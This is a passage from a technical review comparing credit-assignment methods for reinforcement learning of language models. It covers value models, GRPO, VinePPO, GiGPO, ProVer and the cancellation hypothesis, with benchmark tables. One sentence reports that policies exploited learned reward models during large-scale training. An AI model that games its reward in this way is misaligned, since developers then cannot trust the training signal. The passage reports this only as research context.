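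Shan and colleagues measured how well such judgements transfer. They trained an ordinary value model for a fixed policy on one collection of maths problems and compared its predictions with Monte Carlo value estimates. The mean squared error was 0.067 on new problems from the same collection, so a predicted chance of success was typically off by about 0.26. The error nearly doubled to 0.131 on MATH500, an easier set. It was 0.058 on GPQA, a set of science questions, but that doesn't prove better transfer, because values are easy to predict on problems where a policy nearly always fails. Sampling noise in the Monte Carlo estimates accounts for some of the error.

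A value model also takes time to learn. Yue and colleagues found that starting it from a reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, misleads training at first, because a reward model is trained to score finished responses and rates unfinished ones too low. They therefore trained the value model for 50 steps before updating the policy. Without this step, the policy scored 11% instead of 60% on AIME 2024, an American maths competition.

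The same experiments test whether needing only one response per prompt is an advantage. With a budget of 8,192 responses per round, Yue and colleagues compared using 8,192 prompts once each with using 512 prompts 16 times each. Both setups had a value model, and the score was 55 with single responses and 60 with repeated ones. Three runs of the full recipe peaked at 60 to 61, so the difference is probably real, and they attribute it to the contrast between good and bad responses to the same prompt. One response per prompt was therefore workable but not the best use of the budget here, and FlashREINFORCE shows that it doesn't require a value model. The argument for a value model is stronger for long agent tasks, where a second attempt may take a lot of time or compute.

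### Evidence from control tasks

Manvi and colleagues note that in classical reinforcement learning, methods that improve a policy directly from a value function can need far fewer samples. Some of that reduction comes from reusing old data, which has little to do with assigning credit within a response. With an accurate value function, a policy can learn from data that another policy produced, whereas PPO for language models discards each batch after a few updates.

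de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, compared PPO with critic-free training on five simulated tasks. In CartPole the program balances a pole on a cart, in Acrobot it swings up a two-part arm, and in MountainCar it rocks a car out of a valley. HalfCheetah and Humanoid are walking robots. Every method kept PPO's clipped update, practised for a million steps and ran with ten random seeds. The critic-free variants subtracted nothing from the return, a random number, a running average of past returns, or the mean of the batch. A GRPO variant also divided by the standard deviation.

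PPO clearly beat every critic-free variant on all tasks except CartPole, and the critic-free variants performed much like one another. On CartPole, the short task, the critic-free variants often did better. PPO repeatedly reached the maximum score and then collapsed, which de Oliveira and colleagues attribute to too many updates and too little tuning.

PPO had other advantages in this comparison besides its value model. It updated after every 128 steps in each of eight parallel simulations, while the other methods updated only after full episodes. A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so in a million steps PPO had about 980 rounds of updates and the others had 125. PPO also discounted later rewards by 0.99 per step, while the others did not discount. None of the critic-free variants learned HalfCheetah under these settings. GRPO made progress once de Oliveira and colleagues lowered its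 discount factor to 0.9, so the lack of a value model was not the only cause of the failure.

In experiments that varied the settings within PPO, the discount mattered little. Updating mid-episode, using the value model's prediction in place of the rewards still to come, was essential on HalfCheetah, helped on Acrobot and hurt on CartPole. Mid-episode updating provides the early signal that Sutskever described, but PPO for language models usually waits for the finished response.

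Two other disadvantages of the GRPO variant don't apply to language training. Its groups mixed episodes with different starting positions, which may be why groups of 8 did better than larger ones. Responses to one prompt all start from the same text. The variant also gave every step the return of the whole episode, including rewards that the robot had collected before that step. A response with a single final reward has no earlier rewards to include. De Oliveira and colleagues warn that language training differs from their tasks because it has rewards at the end, clear endings and policies that are good from the start.

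### Does a pretrained policy need the help?

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) base the main objection on that last difference. A simulated robot begins with random movements, but a pretrained language model already writes sensible text and puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step. They argue that this makes updates much less noisy, and that earlier reports of severe noise in language tasks came from weak starting models. They also argue that one can treat the whole response as a single action, because appending a token changes the text in a completely predictable way.

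When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with PPO for helpful and harmless dialogue, the reward fell steadily as λ was lowered from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4, λ = 1 without clipping won 52% of the time against the dataset's preferred replies, while standard PPO won 32%. Both methods had a learned value model, so this is evidence against using its predictions to assign credit, but not against using it as a baseline.

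The objection's point about predictable text is much weaker than its point about concentrated probability. Transitions in the previous section's thousand-token example were also perfectly predictable, but the noise scale with a response-level advantage was still about 1,560 because the noise came from the policy's own choices. Concentrating probability does reduce this noise. If the policy picks each irrelevant word with probability 0.99 instead of 0.5, the word's contribution to the variance falls by a factor of 25, and the noise scale drops to about 62.

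But a longer response can cancel that gain. With 25,000 such words instead of 1,000, the noise scale returns to about 1,550. The responses in the λ = 1 and PPO runs of Ahmadian and colleagues averaged 39 and 17 tokens, so their result is weak evidence about reasoning that is tens of thousands of tokens long.

Experiments on long reasoning give mixed support to the case for a learned value model. Yue and colleagues reached 60% on AIME 2024 with a value model, compared with a reported 50% for DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. Plain PPO, which also uses a value model, reached only 5%, so a value model alone was not enough. Their recipe also included extra imitation of correct responses, which DAPO lacks and which needs no value model. Without this imitation the score was 54%, so the value model may account for less than half of the ten-point lead.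 Replacing the length-dependent rule for λ with a fixed value of 0.95 lowered the full recipe's score to 45%, below DAPO's.

Shan and colleagues ran a closer comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model, changing only how advantages were estimated during training. PPO with a pretrained value model learned faster than GRPO early on, as expected from the argument about sample efficiency. By the end, PPO averaged 50.4% across six maths benchmarks and GRPO averaged 50.2%, and repeated runs also came out about even. Only a value model that reasons in text before it predicts finished clearly ahead, at 51.9%, and it needed about twice as much compute per training step as standard PPO.

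## The case that response-level rewards are enough

Developers who train without a value model claim that nobody needs to work out which tokens of a response deserve credit, though they rarely say that all tokens deserve it equally. Misplaced credit averages out over many responses, and they argue that a pretrained policy can learn from as many as it is practical to generate. PPO and GRPO performed almost equally well in the experiments of Shan and colleagues, which fits this view but could also mean that the value model was poor.

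### Cost and difficulty

The original objection to value models, in *DeepSeekMath*, was practical: they use a lot of memory and compute, and they are hard to make accurate. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four networks in memory during PPO: the policy, the value model, the reward model and a frozen copy of the original policy, which limits how far the policy drifts. The policy and value model take up most of the memory because they are being trained. In a common setup, a network in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimiser state, while a frozen one needs 2. At 7 billion parameters each, the value model adds about 112 gigabytes and the frozen copy adds 14.

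The saving in computation is smaller. A value model has to process each response and be trained, but it doesn't generate text, which is usually the slow part. GRPO needs several responses per prompt, but that may not be extra computation, since Yue and colleagues found that even with a value model, 16 responses per prompt gave better results than one.

Patel's objection that half-finished attempts are hard to value comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which argues that a model reflecting on its work may later revise or contradict what it wrote.

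Revision makes the reward harder to predict. But when the policy reliably corrects its mistakes, a mistake barely lowers the expected reward, so there is less to predict. The difficulty matters more when the policy only sometimes recovers.

Guo and colleagues also compared PPO and GRPO on competition maths problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but nearly as well with λ at 1. At 0.95, PPO assigned credit mostly from the value model's predictions, while at 1 it used them only as a baseline.

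In this experiment, assigning credit with an ordinary value model's predictions was harmful, and the group mean was at least as good a baseline as the value model. It's less clear whether this holds for better value models, such as the one Yue and colleagues trained in advance.

### One response as one action

Ahmadian and colleagues propose treating a whole response as one action. Training then becomes a *contextual bandit* problem, in which the model sees a context (the prompt), chooses one action (the response) and receives a reward, which ends the round. Since there is only one action, there is no credit to divide.

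Treating the whole response as a single action changes neither the update nor its noise, because weighting that action by the reward is the same as weighting every token by that reward. Experiments are needed to show whether token-level predictions help in practice.

Ahmadian and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters to summarise posts and to hold helpful and harmless conversations. GPT-4 compared the models' outputs with reference texts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

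| Method | Learned value model | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| λ = 1, no clipping | yes | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| Moving average of past rewards as baseline | no | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | no | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The moving average is a single number, the same for every prompt and token, and it did at least as well as a value model used as a baseline. RLOO's lead is harder to interpret because RLOO trained on more responses per prompt. The responses were all short, so the comparison is weak evidence about long reasoning.

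Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, tested an extreme form of the bandit view. They generated one response per prompt, used the raw 0/1 reward with no baseline, and updated on 32 prompts at a time. A failed response therefore has a weight of zero, so the policy learns only from its successes. They trained three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems.

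On grade-school problems, test accuracy rose from near zero to between 0.45 and 0.60. On harder competition problems, one model's accuracy rose from 0.09 to 0.27, another's rose from 0.22 to 0.27, and the third's stayed at 0.19. The model that started at 0.22 on competition problems started at 0.00 on grade-school problems, even though those are easier. This suggests that much of the grade-school gain came from learning to write answers in the form the grader accepts.

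Xie and colleagues then tested GRPO's advantage function separately from its extra data. They generated eight responses per prompt and used all eight rewards to compute the advantage, but updated the policy on only the first response. Using the group's rewards this way added 0.00 to 0.10 to test accuracy, while raising the number of responses per prompt from 1 to 64 added 0.04 to 0.17. They conclude that the choice of advantage function is not a central concern. Their results support this for small models and responses of at most 1,024 tokens, but the experiment compared a group baseline with no baseline and didn't include a value model.

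### Wrong turns and recovery

The Chinese company Moonshot AI made a different argument in its 2025 report on the model Kimi k1.5, whose training also had no value model. Suppose a model can continue its reasoning with either a correct step or a flawed one. An exact value function would assign a lower value to the flawed step, so standard credit assignment would penalise it. But taking the flawed step and then correcting it is useful practice for long reasoning. A reward for the final answer alone reinforces the whole sequence, including the flawed step.

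This is true of a single recovered response, but not on average. In the die problem, response-level credit penalises the false sum on average exactly as much as a perfect value function would. Both methods also reinforce the correction, and both penalise the false sum less if the policy learns to recover more often.

The argument is stronger against an imperfect value model. A value model learns from past responses. If the policy rarely recovered from mistakes in those responses, the value model may keep rating texts with mistakes too low after the policy has improved. At a low λ, training would then discourage detours that have become harmless. Response-level rewards avoid this delay because they are based on the current policy's responses.

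### DeepSeek-R1 as an existence proof

In 2025, DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that one reward spread over tens of thousands of tokens can teach a model complex reasoning, which people could reasonably have doubted before then. R1-Zero, the first of the two models that Guo and colleagues describe, started from a base model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. Simple programs checked final answers or ran code against tests, a second reward encouraged the required format, and no model graded the reasoning.

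Each update used 16 responses to each of 32 questions. The 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million responses, each limited to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the model took the most common of 16 answers. The responses grew much longer, and the model began to check its work and try alternatives, although it was not rewarded specifically for either.

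These results show that a language model can learn long reasoning without a value model. They don't show that training without one is efficient, because Guo and colleagues didn't train a model of this size with a value model, and their PPO comparison used a far smaller model. A good value model might have reached 77.9% with a fraction of those 5.3 million responses, or it might have added computation with no benefit.

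The base model's existing ability also matters. It was trained on a great deal of maths and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and could already solve some competition problems. *DeepSeekMath* hints at why response-level rewards may be enough in such cases. GRPO made the 7-billion-parameter model's most common answer correct more often, but it didn't raise the chance that at least one of many answers was correct. Training mainly made good responses that the model could already produce more likely. Response-level rewards suit this because they favour some whole responses over others, but they would have little to reinforce if the policy almost never showed the required skill.

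DeepSeek chose to reward only outcomes in R1-Zero even though its earlier work had found a benefit from finer credit. In *DeepSeekMath*, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO learned better when a separate model scored each reasoning step than when it scored only the finished response. For R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for both steps and whole responses because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training and because retraining them takes substantial compute. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one is harder to exploit, but it can't score the steps that led to the answer.

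R1 also succeeded mostly on tasks that could be graded quickly and reliably. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluation took too long, and they report no large improvement there over their earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines, so it wasn't tested on long tasks with tools, where the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* argues that response-level credit becomes less and less informative.

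### Outcome and process supervision

Learning theorists have asked whether training on a total score (*outcome supervision*) is fundamentally worse than training on a score for every step (*process supervision*). *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) supplied well-known evidence for process supervision. It compared reward models by how well they picked the best of 500 solutions to a maths problem. Models trained on step labels did significantly better than those trained on outcome labels, whether the training data included 1 solution per problem or 200. However, picking a finished solution is a different task from training a policy.

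Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that outcome supervision isn't fundamentally harder under certain conditions. A fixed policy has collected $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps each. Every step has a true reward, but the learner sees only each trajectory's total. From a known set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, the learner picks the one whose totals best fit the data and uses it to fill in the missing step rewards. Any algorithm that requires step rewards can then run on the completed data. For any policy, the error in its estimated performance is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

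$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how well the data represent that policy. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the policy takes an action in a state and how often the data-collecting policy did. The theorem assumes that $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward function and that each state includes everything about the past that affects the future. Methods that use every step's reward also need data in proportion to $C$. Hiding the step rewards therefore increases the data requirement by at most a power of $H$, not exponentially.

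The bound guarantees a fixed error only if the amount of data $n$ grows with $H^3$, so trajectories ten times as long need a thousand times as much data for the same guarantee. Because this is only an upper limit, the true requirement may be much lower. The theorem therefore doesn't settle the dispute over value models, which is about whether training needs ten or a thousand times more responses.

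Applying the theorem to text raises a further problem, because the proof relies on trajectories being able to reach the same state by different routes. For example, a robot in a maze may often cross the same junction. Its runs combine many routes to the junction with many routes from it, so a reward function that gave the wrong credit to the first part of each run would get the total reward wrong for some runs. In token-by-token text generation, the state is the whole text so far, so only one route leads to each state.

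Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of individual steps is then essentially coverage of whole trajectories, which can be far worse. If a policy makes each of 1,000 tokens in a response just 10% more likely than the data-collecting policy did, the full response becomes about 10⁴¹ times more likely. Process supervision has the same problem, so the comparison between outcome and process supervision still holds, but both guarantees become nearly meaningless.

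The theorem also covers only data already collected, whereas GRPO generates new responses as the policy changes. The procedure learns a second model to divide each total among the steps, so the theorem supports the view that developers can do without step labels, but not that they can do without a learned model.

With a 0/1 grader, the true reward of every step before the last is zero, so process supervision in the theorem's sense would add no information. Developers want step scores that measure progress. Jia and colleagues prove that using the exact advantages of any fixed policy as step rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. In text, the advantages along a response add up to the final reward minus the value at the prompt, so they rank complete responses exactly as the final reward does. The values $Q$ of the individual actions don't add up in this way, and Jia and colleagues construct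 a case where training on them leads to a much worse policy.

### How a shared reward separates tokens

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, measured each token's log-probability before and after a single GRPO update. Nearly half of the tokens moved against their response's reward, becoming less likely in successful responses or more likely in failed ones. Cheng and colleagues call this *token flipping*. Successful and failed responses had similar shares of boosted and suppressed tokens, and the changes were similar in size. Token flipping largely disappeared when they trained on successful responses alone.

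Flipping is possible because all tokens share the same parameters. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of token $j$'s log-probability, $\eta$ the step size and $N$ the number of tokens in the batch. For a small plain gradient step,

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\left(A_j\,\lVert g_j\rVert^2 + \sum_{k\neq j} A_k\,\langle g_j, g_k\rangle\right).$$

The first term is the token's effect on itself, which has the same sign as its response's advantage. The sum is the *coupling* with every other token in the batch. If enough tokens with similar gradients appear in responses with advantages of the opposite sign, the sum outweighs the first term and the net effect on the token flips sign.

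Cheng and colleagues analyzed only the network's output layer to find out which tokens have similar gradients. There, the coupling between two tokens is the similarity of their hidden states (the vectors that the network computes from the preceding text) multiplied by a factor that depends on the predicted probabilities. If both positions contain the same token, with probabilities $p_j$ and $p_k$, this factor is roughly $(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$. It is 0.49 when both probabilities are 0.3 and 0.0001 when both are 0.99. The second value is so small because a token that the policy was almost certain to choose can hardly become more likely, so its gradient is close to zero.

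This factor is usually close to zero for two different tokens, except when they are alternatives for the same position, so that making one more likely makes the other less likely. In the responses that Cheng and colleagues measured, strong coupling occurred mainly between identical tokens that the policy had chosen with low confidence.

GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so a passage that occurs equally in all responses receives pushes that cancel. A passage that is more common in successful responses keeps a positive net push. In symbols, if $m_i$ is how strongly response $i$ contains some feature and $\bar{m}$ is the group's average, the net signal is

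$$S = \sum_i \hat{A}_i\,m_i = \sum_i \hat{A}_i\,(m_i - \bar{m}),$$

which measures how closely the feature goes together with success. This is the *cancellation hypothesis*: the batch as a whole assigns credit to tokens even though each response has only one advantage.

The earlier group of four responses to the die problem is a small example. Response A wrote the false sum and then corrected it, and its advantage was +1.73. The other three responses failed, and each had an advantage of −0.58. If a passage is coupled equally strongly wherever it occurs, the net signals are as follows:

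| Passage | Responses that contain it | Net signal |
|---|---|---|
| An opening phrase common to all | A, B, C, D | 0 |
| Correction of the double counting | A | +1.73 |
| False sum | A, B | +1.15 |
| Correct chance of no six | C | −0.58 |

The credit for the common phrase cancels out, and the correction rightly gets the most credit. But the false sum gets positive credit and the best method gets negative credit, because four responses are too few. Suppose the group had 80 responses, 40 of them containing the false sum, and that 2 of those 40 succeeded, compared with 18 of the other 40. The net signal on the false sum would then be about −18.5, or an average of −0.46 per response containing it.

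This is the familiar equal-average result applied within one batch, so some effect of this kind is to be expected. The account of how tokens interact is new, and it also suggests why a value model may add less than its defenders expect. They value its ability to apply lessons from one response to another, but the policy's shared parameters already do some of this. How finely they can do it depends on the hidden states. If the network represents "so" before a false step much like "so" before a sound one, the two will wrongly share credit.

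### Testing the hypothesis

Token flipping alone doesn't prove that credit goes to the right tokens, since random interference between tokens would also reverse some signs. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran several more tests.

A masking test removed selected tokens from the update and checked whether another token ended up less likely than after the full update, which would mean the removed tokens had been boosting it. This happened 50% of the time for randomly selected tokens, as expected by chance, and 75% of the time for tokens that were both identical to the one under test and low in confidence. When the removed tokens met only one of these two conditions, the rate was 66% or 43%, depending on the condition.

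The masking test used plain gradient steps rather than Adam, the kind of optimiser normally used in training. Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradient, which would have blurred the contributions of individual tokens. The test is therefore more direct evidence for the analysis of the gradient than for what happens in ordinary training. Considering only the output layer is also a simplification. Updating that layer alone moved about 70% of tokens in the same direction as updating the whole network.

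Another test compared full GRPO updates with updates on successful responses only. Training on successes alone mostly boosted formatting and stock phrases, which are common in successful responses. Including failures reduced those boosts and shifted more of the increase to nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that link reasoning steps.

Cheng and colleagues used a Monte Carlo test to check whether boosted tokens are better choices. For each sampled token, they generated 256 continuations from the text before it and 256 from the text up to and including it. They used these to calculate how much the token improved the chance of success over the policy's alternatives. On average, boosted tokens had higher values than suppressed ones in both successful and failed responses. Repeating the update on the same batch widened the gap.

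The gap in success probability was small, on the order of thousandths. A small gap is expected if most steps hardly affect the outcome, as Kazemnejad and colleagues found. But a single estimate from 256 continuations can easily be off by 0.03, so the result is evidence about averages over many tokens. It shows that GRPO's updates are in the right direction on average, but not that they identify the decisive step in a given response.

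### Keeping successes and failures together

If cancellation matters, training should improve when the responses that need to cancel are in the same update. Common training software often splits a large batch at random into smaller ones and updates the policy after each. Responses to one prompt may then end up in different updates, where their advantages no longer add up to zero. Cheng and colleagues kept all responses to a prompt together. Separately, they delayed each update until they could select a batch with enough successes and failures. The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks.

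| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Prompts kept together | Successes and failures balanced | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The largest gain came on the model whose ordinary GRPO run collapsed during training, so much of that gain came from more stable training. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the average rose by 1.7 points, but the AIME 2025 score fell from 24.2 to 23.0. In a reverse test, putting successes and failures into separate updates substantially reduced performance.

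These results fit the hypothesis, but simpler explanations could also explain them. Keeping a prompt's responses together restores the group baseline in every update, which reduces noise whether or not identical tokens are coupled in the way Cheng and colleagues describe. Balancing the batch changes the mix of training data and discards some responses, so part of its benefit may come from better data selection. It also requires generating more responses per update. The explanation may not matter much to a developer, since both changes require far fewer resources than a value model.

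Learning without a value model also doesn't always require cancellation. Xie and colleagues used raw 0/1 rewards, so no token had a negative weight and there were no opposing signals to cancel, yet most of their models improved. Penalizing failed responses seems to help by making learning more efficient and stable.

The mechanism depends on having both successes and failures to compare. Cheng and colleagues found that the gap in value between boosted and suppressed tokens grew as they raised the batch size from 16 to 96 and the number of responses per prompt from 1 to 8. When nearly all responses failed or nearly all succeeded, the gap shrank and sometimes became negative, so the update favoured the worse tokens. Their experiments covered only maths problems with 0/1 rewards.

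Response-level rewards therefore work least well on hard prompts. If a policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 8 responses has an 8% chance of containing a success, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. Without a success, GRPO learns nothing from the prompt. With exactly one success, GRPO credits every passage that appears only in that response, whether or not it contributed to the answer.

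## The case for step-level credit without a value model

PPO often fails to beat GRPO. Researchers who hold the third position think this is because value networks assign credit badly, not because finer credit is worth little. They agree with PPO's defenders that training should treat a decisive step differently from a harmless one, but they want to do this without training a second network. Kazemnejad and colleagues made the most direct case in work presented at ICML 2025. They measured how well PPO's value networks judge individual steps, then replaced the networks with sampling.

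### Testing PPO's value networks

Kazemnejad and colleagues checked the value network's predictions during PPO training of DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model, on MATH, a set of competition problems. They compared the predictions with estimates close to the true values, which they got by having the policy continue from the end of each reasoning step 256 times and averaging the rewards.

The value networks explained 70% to 90% of the variance in the true values, so they were well trained by the usual measure. But the share of their predictions within 0.05 of the sampled value started low and rose to only about 65%. They often gave high values to nearly hopeless texts and low values to promising ones, and their errors grew towards the end of a response. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the networks had memorised typical openings and could not generalise to later steps, which vary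 more.

The strongest evidence against the value network came from a test of whether it gave its highest prediction to the best of five possible next steps sampled from the same text. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the network stayed near that level for most of training.

A value network can have high explained variance and still rank steps poorly, because it can learn which problems are hard without being able to compare two continuations of the same solution. The ranking test is hard for any method when steps are nearly tied, but sampling a few continuations identified the best step with high accuracy, so many of the differences were large enough to detect. The test covers ordinary value networks, and researchers have since built stronger ones.

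### VinePPO

VinePPO keeps PPO's clipped update and estimates values by sampling:

1. The training code splits each response into reasoning steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation.
2. From the text before each step, the current policy writes $K$ new continuations, nine by default, and the grader scores them.
3. The average reward of these continuations is the estimated value of that text.
4. A step's advantage is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it, and every token in the step gets this advantage. For the last step, the response's actual reward takes the place of the value after it.

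The policy does not train on the extra continuations. Each average is an unbiased estimate, so the average update is correct even with $K=1$.

The table applies this to the response that solves the die problem after a false sum, with invented sampling results.

| Step | Successes before | Successes after | Estimated advantage | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chance of a six is 1/6 | 2 of 9 | 3 of 9 | +0.11 | 0 |
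| 2. False sum, 1/3 | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 | −0.33 | −0.20 |
| 3. Correction | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 | +1.00 | +0.90 |
| 4. Final arithmetic | 9 of 9 | end, reward 1 | 0 | +0.05 |

The false sum gets a negative advantage even though the response succeeded. But sampling noise gives the harmless first step +0.11.

If the chance of success stays at one half across a step, VinePPO's advantage estimate, the difference between two averages of nine continuations, has a variance of 2 × 0.25/9, or about 0.056. GRPO's response-level advantage has a variance of 0.25. With $K=1$ continuation per average, VinePPO's variance would be 0.5, higher than GRPO's, and at $K=2$ the two would be equal. Once the outcome is certain, all continuations get the same reward and VinePPO's noise disappears, while GRPO still applies its advantage to every remaining token.

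In one real response, the model was given f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x and had to find g(4). It needed the x for which f(x) is 4, but it started to calculate f(4), and VinePPO gave that step −0.6. In another response, VinePPO gave one routine line of fraction arithmetic −0.3 and the next +0.4, although neither contained an error or an insight. With nine continuations, noise alone could produce much of that difference.

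### Accuracy and time

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath and the 1.1-billion-parameter RhoMath on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Every method trained on 64 responses per question. VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO, RLOO and two simpler methods. Its lead was larger on MATH, where PPO reached 42.8% with DeepSeekMath, the larger model. VinePPO also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, so it seems to generalize better.

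The table shows how long training on MATH took.

| Model | PPO, seconds per update | VinePPO, seconds per update | Reduction in updates to match PPO's best | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |

For the smaller model, the average update times imply a speedup of only about 1.9 times, but VinePPO is faster by either figure. Raising $K$ from 1 to 3 and then to 9 improved the smaller model's accuracy and shortened training overall, although each update took longer.

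Kazemnejad and colleagues' comparison of PPO with VinePPO changes both how accurate the values are and how they are used, though they say it isolates the effect of credit assignment. Their PPO runs used the value network only as a baseline (λ = 1), while VinePPO takes the difference in value across each step, as PPO would at λ = 0. The network's poor rankings therefore made PPO's updates noisier in this experiment but didn't bias them. Accurate values used to credit steps beat inaccurate values used as a baseline, but the results don't show how much of the gain came from crediting steps and how much from lower noise.

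The responses were also short, at most 1,024 tokens, and the number of tokens VinePPO samples grows with the square of the response length. A 200-token response split into ten steps needs 90 continuations, which together contain about 50 times as many tokens as the response. With steps of the same size, a 20,000-token response would need continuations totaling about 4,500 times as many tokens as the response. Longer steps would reduce the sampling but make the credit coarser.

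### Restarting a text and restarting a task

VinePPO is named after the "vine" variant of a 2015 algorithm for simulated robots. That variant also sampled several continuations from intermediate states, but few researchers could use it because standard simulation software only allowed restarts from the beginning. A language model working on a maths problem can resume from any point, because the text so far is the whole state.

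Restarting from an intermediate step is harder when the agent uses tools. Suppose an agent deletes a file on its sixth turn and a developer wants to know how good that decision was. Feeding the first five turns back to the policy restores the transcript but not the file. The developer also needs a saved copy of the environment, or a way to rebuild it by replaying the earlier actions. This may be possible in a simulator, but it isn't on a live website or in another person's inbox.

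Restoring saved copies of the environment also takes time. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) measured the time per update on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. One method they tested, SPO-tree, branches each attempt into a tree and compares the branches. It generated 35% fewer tokens per update than GRPO, but each update took 7.2 minutes, compared with 3.4 for GRPO. The researchers attribute the delay to restoring environment states and generating the branches one after another.

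### Comparing actions at the same checkpoint

Agents often reach the same state more than once without being restarted from it. For example, eight attempts at one shopping task may all pass through the same page of search results. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) used these repeated states in a method called GiGPO. It finds every state that occurs more than once in a group of trajectories, collects the actions the agent took there and compares their results.

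GiGPO defines the result of an action as the final reward, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for each later action. It subtracts the average result of actions taken from the same state to get a step advantage, then adds this to the GRPO advantage of the whole trajectory. Without the discount, all actions in a successful trajectory would have the same result.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one trajectory, the agent opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. In another, it clicks through to the next page and never finds the product. All three clicks start from the same results page. With a discount factor of 0.95, chosen here for illustration, the discounted return is 0.95 for clicking the right item, 0.86 for the wrong item and 0 for the next page. The average is 0.60, so the step advantages are +0.35, +0.26 and −0.60. These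 rank the clicks correctly, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because it delayed the purchase by only two actions.

The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5 models, using the version of GiGPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Model and task | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 54.4 | 72.8 | 86.1 |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 51.5 | 56.8 | 67.4 |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 80.4 | 77.6 | 90.2 |
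| 7B, WebShop | 68.7 | 66.1 | 75.2 |

GiGPO added about half a second to each six-minute update. Removing either the step advantages or the trajectory advantages clearly lowered performance. The comparison with PPO is less informative because Feng and colleagues gave every method the same settings, which may not suit PPO.

The gains were much smaller when Jung and colleagues tested GiGPO on newer models. Averaged over three tasks, GiGPO beat GRPO by 1.5 points on a 2-billion-parameter model and matched it on a 4-billion-parameter one. On ALFWorld, the larger model already succeeded 94% of the time with GRPO, which left little room for improvement.

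GiGPO also depends on states recurring, as more than 65% did in Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld runs. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that GiGPO needs a rule for when two states count as equivalent. Matched states are often only approximately equivalent, since an agent that returns to a results page after rejecting an item knows more than one seeing the page for the first time. In ordinary reasoning, two responses stop sharing states as soon as their wording differs, so GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

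### Sampling only around a likely turning point

ProVer, the method Jung and colleagues propose, still restarts tasks, but at only two points per group of attempts. It applies to groups in which some attempts succeeded and more than half failed. A language model judge reads one successful attempt and searches the failed ones for common difficulties. It then proposes a segment of at most four turns that may have determined whether an attempt succeeded.

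The reward for a segment comes from measured success rates, not from the judge's opinion. The software restores the environment just before and just after the segment, and the policy finishes the task eight times from each point. If the success rate is higher after the segment, the training code adds the difference to the GRPO advantage of the segment's tokens. For example, suppose two of eight attempts in a group succeed, which gives each success an advantage of 0.75. If the segment is from one of those successes, and the policy succeeds in two of eight continuations before it and six of eight after it, the segment's tokens get 1.25 and the rest of the trajectory keeps 0.75.

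Jung and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models on ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task. The table shows average scores.

| Method | 2B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer uses | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| SPO-chain: sampled values at fixed boundaries | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| CriticSearch: a judge's labels used directly as credit | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| ProVer | 59.4 | 64.4 |

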